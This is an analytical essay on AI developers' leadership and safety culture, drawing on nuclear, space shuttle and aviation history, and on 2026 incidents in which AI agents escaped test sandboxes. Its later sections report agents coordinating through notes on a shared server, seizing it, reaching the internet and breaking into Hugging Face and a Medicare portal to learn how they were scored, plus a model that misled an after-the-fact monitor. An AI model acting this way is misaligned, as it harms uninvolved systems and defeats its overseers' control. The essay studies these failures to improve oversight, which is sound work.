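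These replies suggest that Anthropic's staff can say alarming things in public. They also show that understanding and openness achieve little if everyone feels unable to slow down. Joe Benton, who had left Anthropic's safety team shortly before, argues in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety. He does not single out one company's leaders. He joined METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, because he doubts that politicians will restrain AI development while only the companies can see it.

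Departures are an imperfect guide to the quality of a company's leadership. El Observador lists 11 people who left before Coxon and publicly voiced criticism or concerns, ten from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. Their reasons differed, and one of them, an OpenAI hardware chief, objected to a Pentagon contract. OpenAI is also the older company, so its higher count does not by itself show that its executives led badly.

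### Whether safety-minded staff should leave

A month after Coxon's announcement, Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped to create modern AI, appealed to the staff of frontier companies to quit if they truly prioritised safety. *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026) argues that safety teams are not slowing the race enough, partly because their work can conflict with the main goal of making the next model easier to ship. Bengio had recently heard Altman and Amodei describe the danger to the UN Security Council much as he did, but he thinks they are not acting like leaders who really believe they have a choice.

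Bengio admits that he once believed what he needed to believe in order to keep doing work he loved, and he suspects others of doing the same. He also runs LawZero, a non-profit that wants to hire the people he is addressing. He grants that staff inside a company have information and resources that outsiders lack.

A year earlier, Carlsmith had made the case for staying. He wrote that no developer had an adequate plan for superintelligence, and that a wiser world would not let any of them build it. But he thought a frontier company could do useful things that outsiders could not, such as testing methods on the strongest models and producing credible evidence of danger. He thought an employee might do good there even if the company did harm overall. He also listed risks: the job might change his views, his presence might make the company look safer than it was, and Anthropic already employed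 a large share of the field's talent.

Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they rejected which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and he says the companies then take more interest in those practices. thezvi likes the idea but suspects that some candidates name whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear.

Coxon told *Time* that many colleagues had accepted the race and tried to make their own work as safe as possible. Bengio's argument is strong for them, since they lend the company their reputation and skill without affecting its direction. It is weaker for someone who can delay a release or show a regulator what has gone wrong. If all such people left, executives would hear bad news only from people less inclined to deliver it. An employee could decide in advance which broken promise or ignored warning would be reason enough to leave, and tell a friend outside the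 company. Carlsmith did part of this when he wrote that losing his freedom to publish would be a strong reason to leave.

### The limits Altman and Brockman proposed

On 30 November 2026 Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future, and invited every frontier developer to make the same commitment. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) sets out their two principles. The first is that the industry should limit how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and raise the limit as safety methods and human abilities improve. The second is that a developer should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models pass each of a series of capability thresholds.

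The first threshold would depend on whether developers can still monitor their models. OpenAI says monitoring has become harder as the models improve. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces the idea to an essay that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published on 22 November.

OpenAI suggests measuring capability with a combination of perplexity and other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. It is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to each actual next token in a passage. If that mean is one in eight, the perplexity is 8, which is the same uncertainty as a choice among eight equally likely options.

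Companies divide text into tokens differently, which makes their scores hard to compare. Suppose two models give the same total probability to a passage, but one company splits it into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,000. If the first model's perplexity is 8, the second's is 8^1.3, or about 15, although they predict the passage equally well. Companies could correct for this by measuring per character, but they would also need to use the same text. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Pachocki accepts that scores are hard to compare and miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published scores with internal code, so outsiders cannot check them.

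The statement is mixed evidence of what OpenAI's leaders are like. They accepted in principle a limit on their own product and published figures that rivals might find useful. OpenAI also says that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at "real competitive cost", without knowing whether rivals held themselves to comparable standards. But the proposal gives no number for the first threshold and leaves open who would enforce it. A promise never to build something under certain conditions requires no sacrifice until those conditions arrive. OpenAI would sacrifice more if it published the threshold and the monitoring result a model must achieve, then held back a model that fell short.

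### Whether character can be checked at all

A sceptic might say that attention to leaders is a mistake because nobody can see into an executive's character, ambitious people learn to say the right things, and a good chief executive may have a bad successor. Tech Trenches makes a similar point with an example from programming. Its author gave a coding agent a written rule in capital letters, and the agent broke it twice. He concluded that a written rule is only a request, whereas code that blocks the action enforces the rule. He considers Anthropic's new rule a request too. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on making models more capable. Safety research is exempt, and Anthropic decides which research counts.

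Outsiders should not rely on professed values, as the sceptic says, but every structure depends on the people who operate it, including outside inspection. An inspector who decided which research counts as safety work would need technical understanding and the nerve to say no. In 1977, pilots already needed clearance before taking off, and the KLM first officer knew this. The rule failed because the man with the most authority was in a hurry and his colleagues did not insist on it.

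Past conduct also reveals some of a leader's character. Nuclear regulators learned something about the managers at Three Mile Island from how their company had handled cheating and false records. Past conduct is an imperfect guide, especially when the stakes rise, and Rickover was strict about reactors but lax about gifts. It is still a better guide than an interview or an essay. A regulator could ask a developer for the last ten times staff objected to a launch or an experiment, find out what the executives did each time, and talk privately to the objectors.

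## Safety culture and whether organisations can be made reliable

Safety culture is the set of shared habits and priorities that shapes the decisions people make when nobody is checking. It matters because even an excellent chief executive sees very little of what happens in a company. An engineer who notices an odd reading late at night, for example, decides alone whether to stop, report it or carry on.

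### Where the term came from

Advisers to the IAEA introduced the term "safety culture" in 1986, in their first report on Chernobyl. People used it loosely until the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) defined it as the characteristics and attitudes of organisations and individuals that give safety issues the attention they deserve "as an overriding priority". Managers provide a framework of clear responsibilities, training and audits, and staff respond to it. The advisers insisted that good procedures are not enough if people follow them mechanically. They also expected every nuclear operator to answer, "But this is what we do already", so they added a long list of questions for organisations to ask themselves.

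Early on 26 April 1986, Chernobyl's staff were testing whether a turbine could briefly power the cooling pumps as it slowed down. They had planned to run the test at 700 megawatts, but the reactor's power fell to 30 and they could raise it only to 200. They changed the test on the spot and went ahead with almost all the control rods out of the core. The day before, they had run the reactor for about 11 hours with its emergency cooling system switched off.

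Control rods normally absorb neutrons and slow the chain reaction. At Chernobyl each rod had a graphite section below the absorbing part. When a fully withdrawn rod began to enter the core, the graphite pushed neutron-absorbing water out of the lower part of its channel, which sped up the reaction there. The emergency shutdown, which inserted the rods, probably helped to destroy the reactor.

In 1986, Soviet experts blamed Chernobyl's operators for the accident, and the IAEA's advisers largely accepted that explanation. The advisers' second report, in 1992, put much more weight on the reactor's design and on the Soviet regulators. Some of the operators' supposed violations had not broken any rule. Staff at another plant, Ignalina in Lithuania, had discovered the flaw in the control rods in 1983. The chief designer told the other plants and said that changes would follow, but made none. Chernobyl's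 operators also did not know what had caused an accident at a similar reactor in Leningrad in 1975. The advisers still condemned the improvised test, but found a poor safety culture throughout the Soviet nuclear industry, including among designers and regulators.

Poor safety culture is such a broad diagnosis that it can explain almost any accident. Better control rods might have prevented the Chernobyl explosion whatever the operators' attitudes. The concept is more useful for explaining why people who had known about a dangerous flaw for three years left it in place.

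### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

Three months before Chernobyl, on 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets because the cold morning had left the two rubber O-rings too stiff to seal it.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan investigated the decision to launch Challenger and published her account in 1996. She found that most people had followed the rules, and that the rules had let them accept more and more damage. She had expected to find managers who broke rules to keep to the schedule. She called what she found the normalization of deviance. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes it as treating a degraded state as normal because it has caused no visible harm so far.

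The design allowed for no damage to the O-rings. In 1981, after the shuttle's second flight, engineers found that hot gas had eroded one. They studied the damage, decided that the ring still had a safe margin and that the second ring would act as a backup, and formally accepted the risk. When later flights came back with more damage, they compared it with damage they had already accepted, so each step looked small. Some officials claimed a safety factor of three because the erosion had gone only a third of the way through the ring's radius. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, rejected this reasoning. The ring should not have eroded at all, so the erosion showed that NASA did not understand the joint.

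On the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended waiting until the temperature reached at least 53°F (12°C), the lowest at which a shuttle had flown. NASA managers challenged them. The engineers' evidence looked weak because they had concentrated on the flights with O-ring damage, and those flights had launched in both warm and cool weather. The link with temperature was much clearer across all 24 flights. O-rings had been damaged on all four flights with joint temperatures of 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 warmer flights. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage was (7 × 6 × 5 × 4)/(24 × 23 × 22 × 21), or about one in 300. Thiokol's managers conferred privately, overruled their engineers and approved the launch.

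An AI developer could drift in the same way. Suppose it decides that a model may deceive testers in at most 1% of trials. A new model does so in 1.3%, and the company accepts this after a careful review. If it compares each later model with the one before and accepts another 0.3 percentage points each time, the tenth model will deceive testers in 4% of trials, although nobody decided that 4% was safe. To prevent this, the company could compare every result with the original limit and require someone outside the team to approve each exception.

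### Whether good management can prevent accidents

In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study what they called high-reliability organisations, which ran dangerous technology for long periods with very few serious accidents. Their main cases were US air traffic control, a Californian nuclear plant and the Navy's aircraft carriers, where crews that include many very young sailors land jets on a moving deck close to fuel and bombs. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later summarised this research in five principles in *Managing the Unexpected* (2001).

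| Principle | What people do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | They treat small faults as possible signs of larger ones | A sailor on the carrier Carl Vinson reported losing a tool on deck. Officers diverted aircraft to land until the crew found it, then commended him at a ceremony |
| Reluctance to simplify | They keep looking after they find a convenient explanation | Staff at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant did the opposite. They kept replacing filters clogged with rust and acid deposits, and blamed minor leaks. In 2002 workers found that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's lid |
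| Sensitivity to operations | They watch the work as it happens | When traffic is heavy, air traffic controllers gather around a busy colleague to look for conflicts the colleague might miss |
| Commitment to resilience | They prepare to recover from errors as well as prevent them | Pilots go to full power when they touch a carrier's deck, so they can take off again if the hook misses the wires |
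| Deference to expertise | They let whoever knows most about a problem decide, whatever their rank | The most junior sailor on deck can stop a landing |

The Union of Concerned Scientists (2017), a frequent critic of the nuclear industry, says that severe safety problems arose at Davis-Besse and at the Millstone plant in Connecticut because managers ignored workers or retaliated against them.

The Berkeley group chose organisations with good records, which limits what its research can prove. If failing organisations also hold ceremonies and gather around busy colleagues, those habits do not explain the good records.

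The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his work on the accident at Three Mile Island, that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, however good their management. In a complex system, parts can affect each other in ways that operators neither foresee nor understand at the time. Tight coupling means that one event leads quickly to the next, with little slack in which to intervene. A nuclear plant has both properties. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, because someone can usually correct a mistake in one department before it spreads.

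The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of components. A system with 100 components has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, and engineers cannot test every combination of faults. Adding safety devices may not help, because each one is another component that can interact with the rest.

Perrow also argued that such a system places contradictory demands on its staff. Because it is complex, people on the spot must be able to improvise, but because it is tightly coupled, they must also carry out a central plan immediately. He thought no organisation could do both well. The Berkeley researchers replied that aircraft carriers did, because their crews followed rank in routine work and deferred to specialists when the pace rose. Perrow thought better managers could not make nuclear power and nuclear weapons safe enough, so society should give them up.

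A developer that lets thousands of AI agents work on shared code runs the kind of system Perrow considered dangerous, because the agents affect one another's work in ways nobody planned and act within seconds. The company can loosen the coupling by making agents wait for approval before they change a security setting or contact an outside network. That would slow the agents down but give people time to understand a problem before it spread.

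### Sagan's search through the nuclear weapons records

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) by studying the US nuclear arsenal. He found a long series of near misses through archives and interviews, although this should have been an easy case for the optimists. The armed forces had money, discipline and leaders who dreaded an accidental war, and no such war had happened.

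Several false alarms took place during the Cuban missile crisis. On the night of 25 October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure, probably a bear, climbing the fence. He shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm, which also sounded at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, somebody had wired the alarm wrongly, and it sounded the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his headlights to stop them. Three days later, radar operators in New Jersey reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida. They were running a test tape of an attack just as a satellite came over the horizon.

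Sagan also found cases in which extra safeguards created new dangers. The Air Force kept a bomber with nuclear weapons circling near its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland. If the radar went silent, the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed it. In January 1968 one of these bombers caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base. If it had hit the radar, commanders might have mistaken the accident for the start of a Soviet attack. Military units often failed to learn from such events because officers played down mistakes to protect their careers.

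Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained the record better. La Porte objected that Sagan had wrongly treated the work of La Porte's group as a rival to that theory. He said the group had studied how some organisations become very safe and had never claimed that any could avoid accidents forever.

The absence of an accidental war does not show which theory is right. Even if the chance had been 1% every year, the world would have had about a two in three chance of getting through 40 years without one (0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67). Near misses are just as ambiguous, because they may show either that the defences worked or that everyone was lucky. Both theories are hard to refute, because an optimist can say after an accident that the organisation was not really a high-reliability one, and a pessimist can say after a safe decade that the accident has yet to come. Sagan's evidence does show that even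 a rich, disciplined organisation with strong reasons to be careful can come close to disaster repeatedly and hide this from itself.

### Measuring a culture

In *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014) used a survey of 2,876 workers at 63 US nuclear sites, nearly all of those in the country. They compared each site's average answers with measures of its performance, such as unplanned shutdowns and problems that inspectors had found. Sites with better survey scores generally performed better over the same period, but the scores were less consistently related to performance in the following year.

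This is some of the best evidence available, but the sample is smaller than it looks. The study compares sites, so it has 63 data points, each based on about 46 workers. With that many sites, a correlation must exceed about 0.25 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and a correlation of that size explains only about 6% of the differences between sites. The direction of cause is also unclear. A good culture may prevent unplanned shutdowns, or a year without any may make staff think better of their employer. No site had a major accident, so the study cannot show whether culture prevents disasters. Two of the researchers worked for the US nuclear regulator and the third for the industry's own safety institute, so they had good access to data but were not outsiders.

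Survey results also depend on who is asked. *I Asked 30,000 People in the Nuclear Industry About Safety Culture* found that managers almost always had a more positive view of the culture than the people doing the work. An AI developer that relied on its executives' opinions would probably overrate its own culture. A large gap between the two groups could be a warning sign, because it suggests that a lot of bad news isn't reaching executives.

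Much less is known about how to improve a poor culture. PNNL, a US government laboratory that reviewed the research for the nuclear regulator, called for more attention to how organisations create, maintain and strengthen their safety cultures.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Engineers understand the physics of reactors and airliners well, keep a design stable for years, and can specify what each part must do. AI developers do fast-moving research on systems they cannot fully explain, and they replace their main product every few months.

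Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, spent six years as a physicist at an engineering firm where colleagues built guidance systems for nuclear missiles and a sensor to fly through the sun's outer atmosphere. He says they knew exactly what their devices had to do. For example, a sensor might have to report one quantity every few milliseconds, within a stated margin of error and stated environmental limits. They understood each device well enough to predict its test results, so a surprising result meant they had missed something.

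Byrnes then imagines an AI that could found and run a company as Jeff Bezos did with Amazon. In 1994 nobody could have written instructions for running Amazon's cloud computing business, because Bezos and his staff had not yet invented it. Such an AI would be valuable because it could handle situations its makers had not foreseen, so they could not specify the right actions in advance.

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI recommended long, detailed specifications. Developers already write these for chatbots, with guidance on requests for medical advice or help with weapons, and extend them as models improve. Byrnes accepts that a developer could try to specify only what an AI must not do, such as break the law, but he says nobody understands these systems well enough to guarantee even that.

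One reply is that developers can make a model extremely reliable at narrow tasks, such as resisting a particular kind of attack, and then build larger systems from reliable parts. Byrnes answers that reliability in familiar conditions is different from robustness in new ones. A car that works 99.99% of the time on a warm, dry indoor track may fail immediately in cold rain. Even 99.99% may be too low for a long-running agent. If each of 10,000 steps independently has a 99.99% chance of success, the agent has about a 37% chance of making no errors.

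Gradual progress does not reassure him either. He compares it to testing whether a nuclear bomb will ignite the atmosphere by trying a tenth of the planned yield, then two tenths. The small tests are safe, but they do not show what happens at full power. This comparison assumes that the danger appears at some threshold and that weaker systems give little warning of it. If misbehaviour increases steadily with ability, as some recent incidents suggest, developers will learn a good deal from weaker systems.

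Byrnes thinks AI developers need the deep understanding and predictive tests of older engineering fields even more than those fields do, because people may get only one chance with an AI that could take power permanently. He objects to assuming that developers already have them.

Kroll and colleagues are more confident that the old lessons apply. They argue that the supposed novelty of machine learning has led developers to abandon ordinary discipline, such as writing down requirements and tracing each design decision back to them. Complex software has always surprised its makers, and they may be surprised only because they understood it poorly. In 2024, a faulty update to a popular security program disabled computers around the world, and no AI was involved. Accidents can also happen when every part works as its designer intended, so a model that passes its tests may still be unsafe when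 a company connects it to other systems.

This answers the claim that AI is too strange for safety engineering, but it does not fully answer Byrnes. Kroll and colleagues reject discussion of disasters from hypothetical future AI as a distraction, so they do not address his hardest case. Their paper came out in July 2026, the same month an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face. An AI that acts outside its developer's control is no longer purely hypothetical, although that model was far from able to take over the world.

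### What still carries over

High-reliability organisations mostly repeat similar tasks and learn quickly whether they have made a mistake. A carrier crew knows within seconds whether a landing went well, whereas an alignment researcher with a wrong theory might not find out for years. Some of the five principles therefore suit AI research poorly. For instance, deferring to expertise is hard if people who don't understand alignment cannot tell who does, as Yudkowsky warned.

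However, much of the work at an AI company is not research of this kind. Every day, staff also move weights between machines, isolate test environments, answer alerts and give agents access to internal systems, and a mistake often shows up quickly. An engineer who finds an agent with access it should not have is like a sailor who has lost a tool, and a company can stop the agents and thank the engineer. This would not show whether the next model is aligned, but it could prevent many of the ordinary mistakes that let a misaligned model do damage.

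Borrowed rules can also make a company less safe. Suppose it copies a long checklist from aviation, and half the items make no sense for AI. Staff will skip those items, see no harm, and learn that checklists are optional. They may then skip an item that matters. A developer that adapts a rule from another industry should be able to explain which danger the rule addresses, and should drop it if there is none.

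Organisations can also take years to become safer. *Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment is organizationally hard* cites a group of hospitals in Iowa that took about eight years to become much safer. One hospital group is weak evidence of how long other organisations need, but a developer that expects dangerous AI within a few years can't count on changing its habits at the last moment.

Hatz found a similar warning in the history of nuclear weapons. One work in her review argues against postponing AI safety research until just before powerful AI arrives, because key ideas would leak even under security as tight as the Manhattan Project's. Rivals would then stay close behind the leader, leaving it little time for safety.

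Her review also lists the usual objections to the nuclear comparison. AI has uses throughout the economy, software is hard to detect, private companies do most of the work, experts disagree about the risks, and the technology changes quickly. Hatz thinks these objections matter less than critics suppose, because many writers use the comparison for purposes that do not require the two technologies to be alike, such as borrowing a concept or learning from a failed policy. Finding that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI is also useful. Her argument supports studying nuclear power closely, but anyone who wants to copy a nuclear rule must still show that the relevant conditions are similar.

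Hatz describes a model of technology races in which investing in safety sometimes increases the total danger, because it leads competitors to release less mature systems sooner. A developer with an excellent safety culture could increase the danger in the same way if it treated its good record as permission to move faster.

### Robinson's account of OpenAI

In October 2026 David Robinson announced his resignation from OpenAI in an essay for *The Atlantic* titled "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He had worked at the company for three and a half years, helped draft its Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 model launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*.

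Robinson mainly criticised "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards when problems appear. He thought this had served the company well, but that the consequences of failure were growing with the models' abilities. He said the company now needed "something much closer to perfection the first time", as quoted in Drudge Retort's *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*. La Porte's group had studied organisations in this position, which cannot rely on trial and error because they might not survive their first serious error.

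He called his colleagues smart and hard-working, and wrote that they tried to make good choices. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* reports that he blamed a culture of "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they arise, among people who had succeeded through extreme confidence. This resembles Vaughan's account of NASA, where capable people made a series of decisions that looked reasonable. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that he felt he should have stayed and fought to change the thinking, but found this nearly impossible at the company's pace.

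OpenAI replied that it was working with more outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring to catch problems earlier in training. It also said, "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra supports that statement. But Robinson complained that OpenAI takes too little care before something goes wrong, and a company can respond well to bad test results while still relying too much on fixing problems after they appear.

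His complaint resembles an earlier one. In May 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported that Jan Leike had used the phrase "safety culture" in his own criticism of the company. Similar complaints from two senior people more than two years apart suggest a lasting problem. But both men had decided to leave, and satisfied employees rarely write publicly about safety culture. A confidential survey of all staff, run by outsiders who compared managers' answers with engineers', would be better evidence than a resignation or a company statement.

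Robinson proposed that AI companies rely more on safety experts from other fields and run their operations more like nuclear plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection so that one human error cannot cause a disaster. Robinson also proposed that, before building much more capable systems, companies develop new science to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is watching. This second proposal concedes much of Byrnes's argument, because a nuclear engineer can teach a developer how to arrange its safeguards but cannot predict what a model will do unobserved.

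### Why managers cannot install a culture

Kroll and colleagues warn against responding to criticism like Robinson's with a ready-made solution, such as a training course, a set of published values or an official critic. Following the sociologist Susan Silbey, they write that engineers often treat culture as if it were an operating system to install. A culture develops from what an organisation has rewarded and punished over the years, and staff notice if newly published values contradict their experience.

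Experiments on group decisions have found that appointing a devil's advocate has limited effect when the others know that the person is only playing a part. Even a sincere critic needs access to information, protection from retaliation and some influence over the result. Thiokol's engineers voiced sincere objections to the Challenger launch but had no power to stop it.

When Silicon Valley Bank's own test showed that a rise in interest rates would hurt the bank, its risk department changed the assumptions in the model. About two and a half years later, after interest rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and collapsed in a run by its depositors. An AI developer would make the same mistake if it loosened a threshold because a model had crossed it.

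Kroll and colleagues think dissent works best when an organisation has agreed beforehand which concerns will be decisive, so that staff do not have to win the argument each time. They find a precedent in the technology industry, where engineers who keep large websites running often have an "error budget", a fixed amount of failure that the company will tolerate. A service with a 99.9% availability target may be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once it has used up those minutes, the company releases no new features until the service is stable again. Executives can usually overrule the engineers, but they must then accept a written review of what happened.

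Error budgets would need changes before they could govern dangerous AI, because no company should have a monthly allowance of escaped models. A developer could set the allowance at zero and agree in advance that any unexplained escape will halt all similar tests until engineers find the cause. Error budgets for websites also suit a company's interests unusually well, because customers notice outages. Kroll and colleagues conclude that when safety conflicts with a company's interests in both the short and the long term, the commitment to safety has to come from outside, through regulation or similar pressure.

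## Containing tests, reporting incidents and learning from them

A rule to halt testing after a model escapes works only if someone notices the escape and takes it seriously. In 2026, models from four developers got into other organisations' computer systems during tests, and in several cases the developer took weeks or months to find out.

Tests of a model's hacking ability need security that keeps the model in, whereas most of a developer's security is meant to keep thieves out. Developers switch off some of the model's usual safeguards for these tests, because they would learn little about what it could do if it refused to attack anything. The model then works in a sandbox, an isolated group of computers, with instructions to break into a practice target. If the isolation fails, the model may attack real systems instead. The people it could harm never agreed to the test, so the developer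 has a duty to contain the model, much as a laboratory has a duty to contain a dangerous virus it grows.

### The incidents of 2026

Of the victims in the best-documented incidents, only Hugging Face seems to have noticed the break-in itself.

| Incident | Date of the break-in | Who noticed first | Developer told the victim | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
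| OpenAI model and Australia's Medicare portal | 19 June | OpenAI, by 12 August | 10 September | 24 September by the Australian government |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | From April | Anthropic, 24 July | 27 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | Anthropic, August | By September | September |

Hugging Face hosts AI models and data for other companies. The programmer Simon Willison notes that when Hugging Face disclosed the attack, it did not yet know which model had carried it out. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Three days later, OpenAI realised that its own models were probably responsible.

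OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes several earlier warnings. During training in May, agents that should have been working alone began leaving notes for one another on a shared server that supplied their software. By 26 May some had used the server to reach the internet. A team inside OpenAI saw both kinds of activity at about that time, but the leaders who later handled the security response did not know how significant it was. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm. Responders traced the activity to a hacking test, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue. A week later the agents overloaded the server and it failed. After discovering that agents had taken control of the server, staff rebuilt it and restarted hacking tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day.

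The test gave agents a reason to cheat. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some tasks were impossible. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their notes during the attack on Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack, mainly to find out how OpenAI would score their work. Training may have accidentally reinforced some of this behaviour, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

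Better-behaved models might not have attacked anyone, but OpenAI's monitoring and its response to warnings also failed. One team's observation did not prompt the people who could have stopped the tests to act. The company's reasoning monitors did not cover these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It now requires monitoring for all training and testing in which its strongest models use tools. It is also writing clearer rules on who must respond to a warning, who can stop a test and who can approve a restart. OpenAI (2026) did not mention the warnings of May and June in its first announcement, on 21 July.

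In an internal test, OpenAI asked an agent to research medical spending in Australia. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It saw internal file names and non-public statistics, but apparently no patient records. Jose and Thomas report in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (2026) that the government's systems failed to detect the intrusion. OpenAI found it in August while searching billions of old training and test runs for misbehaviour.

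Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company searched 141,006 test runs for similar incidents after OpenAI's announcement. Staff stopped all hacking tests on the first day and had found three incidents by the second day. An outside company, Irregular, had built the test systems. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open, and neither had noticed. In the most serious case, a model reached a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems.

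Anthropic at first called these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to believe that the targets were part of the exercise. It revised that explanation in September, after testing how the models responded to altered evidence. It concluded that they had been too ready to dismiss signs that they were on the real internet, and had pursued their task recklessly. Anthropic also disclosed the fourth incident, which its first search had missed. Staff had found it while collecting records for an outside investigation by METR.

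Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the sandbox. It now asks outside testers to check that the sandbox is sealed before every test, confirm that each task has a solution, tell the model plainly what it must not touch, and monitor it as it works.

Extra layers matter because developers run so many tests. Six of the 141,006 runs in the July review led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a million runs would produce about 43 break-ins. A monitor that independently stopped 99% of them would cut the expected number to less than one. But layers do not always fail independently. When Anthropic tried its new after-the-fact monitors on the worst incident, the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation misled the monitor too. A different monitor, which can block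 actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour.

Google and Meta have also disclosed that their agents entered outside systems, Meta in August and Google in September. According to Fortune, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October, most of them from May or June. Transformer reports that OpenAI took at least ten weeks to disclose that a model had ignored instructions to keep its test results private and posted them on GitHub. A long list of incidents may mean that a company has many problems or that it looks hard for them. Outsiders cannot tell which unless all the companies search their records in the same way.

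### How aviation learns from near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. For people outside OpenAI, the trouble on its server in early July was a near miss, and it came a week before the attack on Hugging Face.

In 1974, airlines learned the value of sharing such warnings. A United Airlines crew misunderstood an approach to Washington and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. Six weeks after the near miss, on 1 December, a TWA airliner on the same approach descended too early and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

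The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the job of collecting reports passed to NASA, which understands aircraft but cannot punish pilots. NASA has since received around two million reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew.

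People also need a reason to report. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it to NASA within ten days, the FAA can still record the violation but will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence. This protection does not cover crimes, accidents, or pilots with another violation on record in the previous five years. Without it, a pilot who strayed from an assigned altitude unnoticed would risk a penalty by reporting the mistake.

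NASA's analysts read the reports and may phone an author for details. They then return the slip that carries the author's name and remove anything else that would identify a person or an airline. This protects authors from their employers as well as from the FAA. The analysts look for precursors, smaller faults that tend to come before accidents. If several crews confuse the same two runways, NASA can alert the airport and the FAA before two aircraft collide. The reports cannot show how common a fault is, because nobody knows how many people saw it and did not report it.

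A different body, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates accidents. It neither regulates airlines nor operates aircraft. A crash in 1935 that killed a US senator, Bronson Cutting, had shown the danger of letting an agency investigate accidents that its own work might have caused. The government bureau that investigated the crash also ran the radio beacons that guided pilots. It blamed the airline, but a Senate committee later blamed the bureau and its faulty equipment. The NTSB can criticise the FAA as freely as it criticises an airline. Airlines and manufacturers lend it experts, but the board controls the investigation and writes the conclusions.

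METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack resembled an NTSB investigation in some ways, but METR had much less power and, unlike the NTSB, depended on the company inviting it. Three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. METR said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. It also acknowledged that concern about discouraging developers from inviting investigators in future had influenced some drafting and editing decisions, though it stood by its conclusions.

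METR studied how the agents behaved, but not why staff let the test continue on 27 June. Other developers need to know why, since their on-call staff must also interpret strange alerts. Anthropic has agreed to give METR wider access, initially for eight weeks, including records from outside the period of the incidents and permission for employees to share confidential information. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and to be able to run the models involved and study their training data.

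### The Medicare breach under aviation's rules

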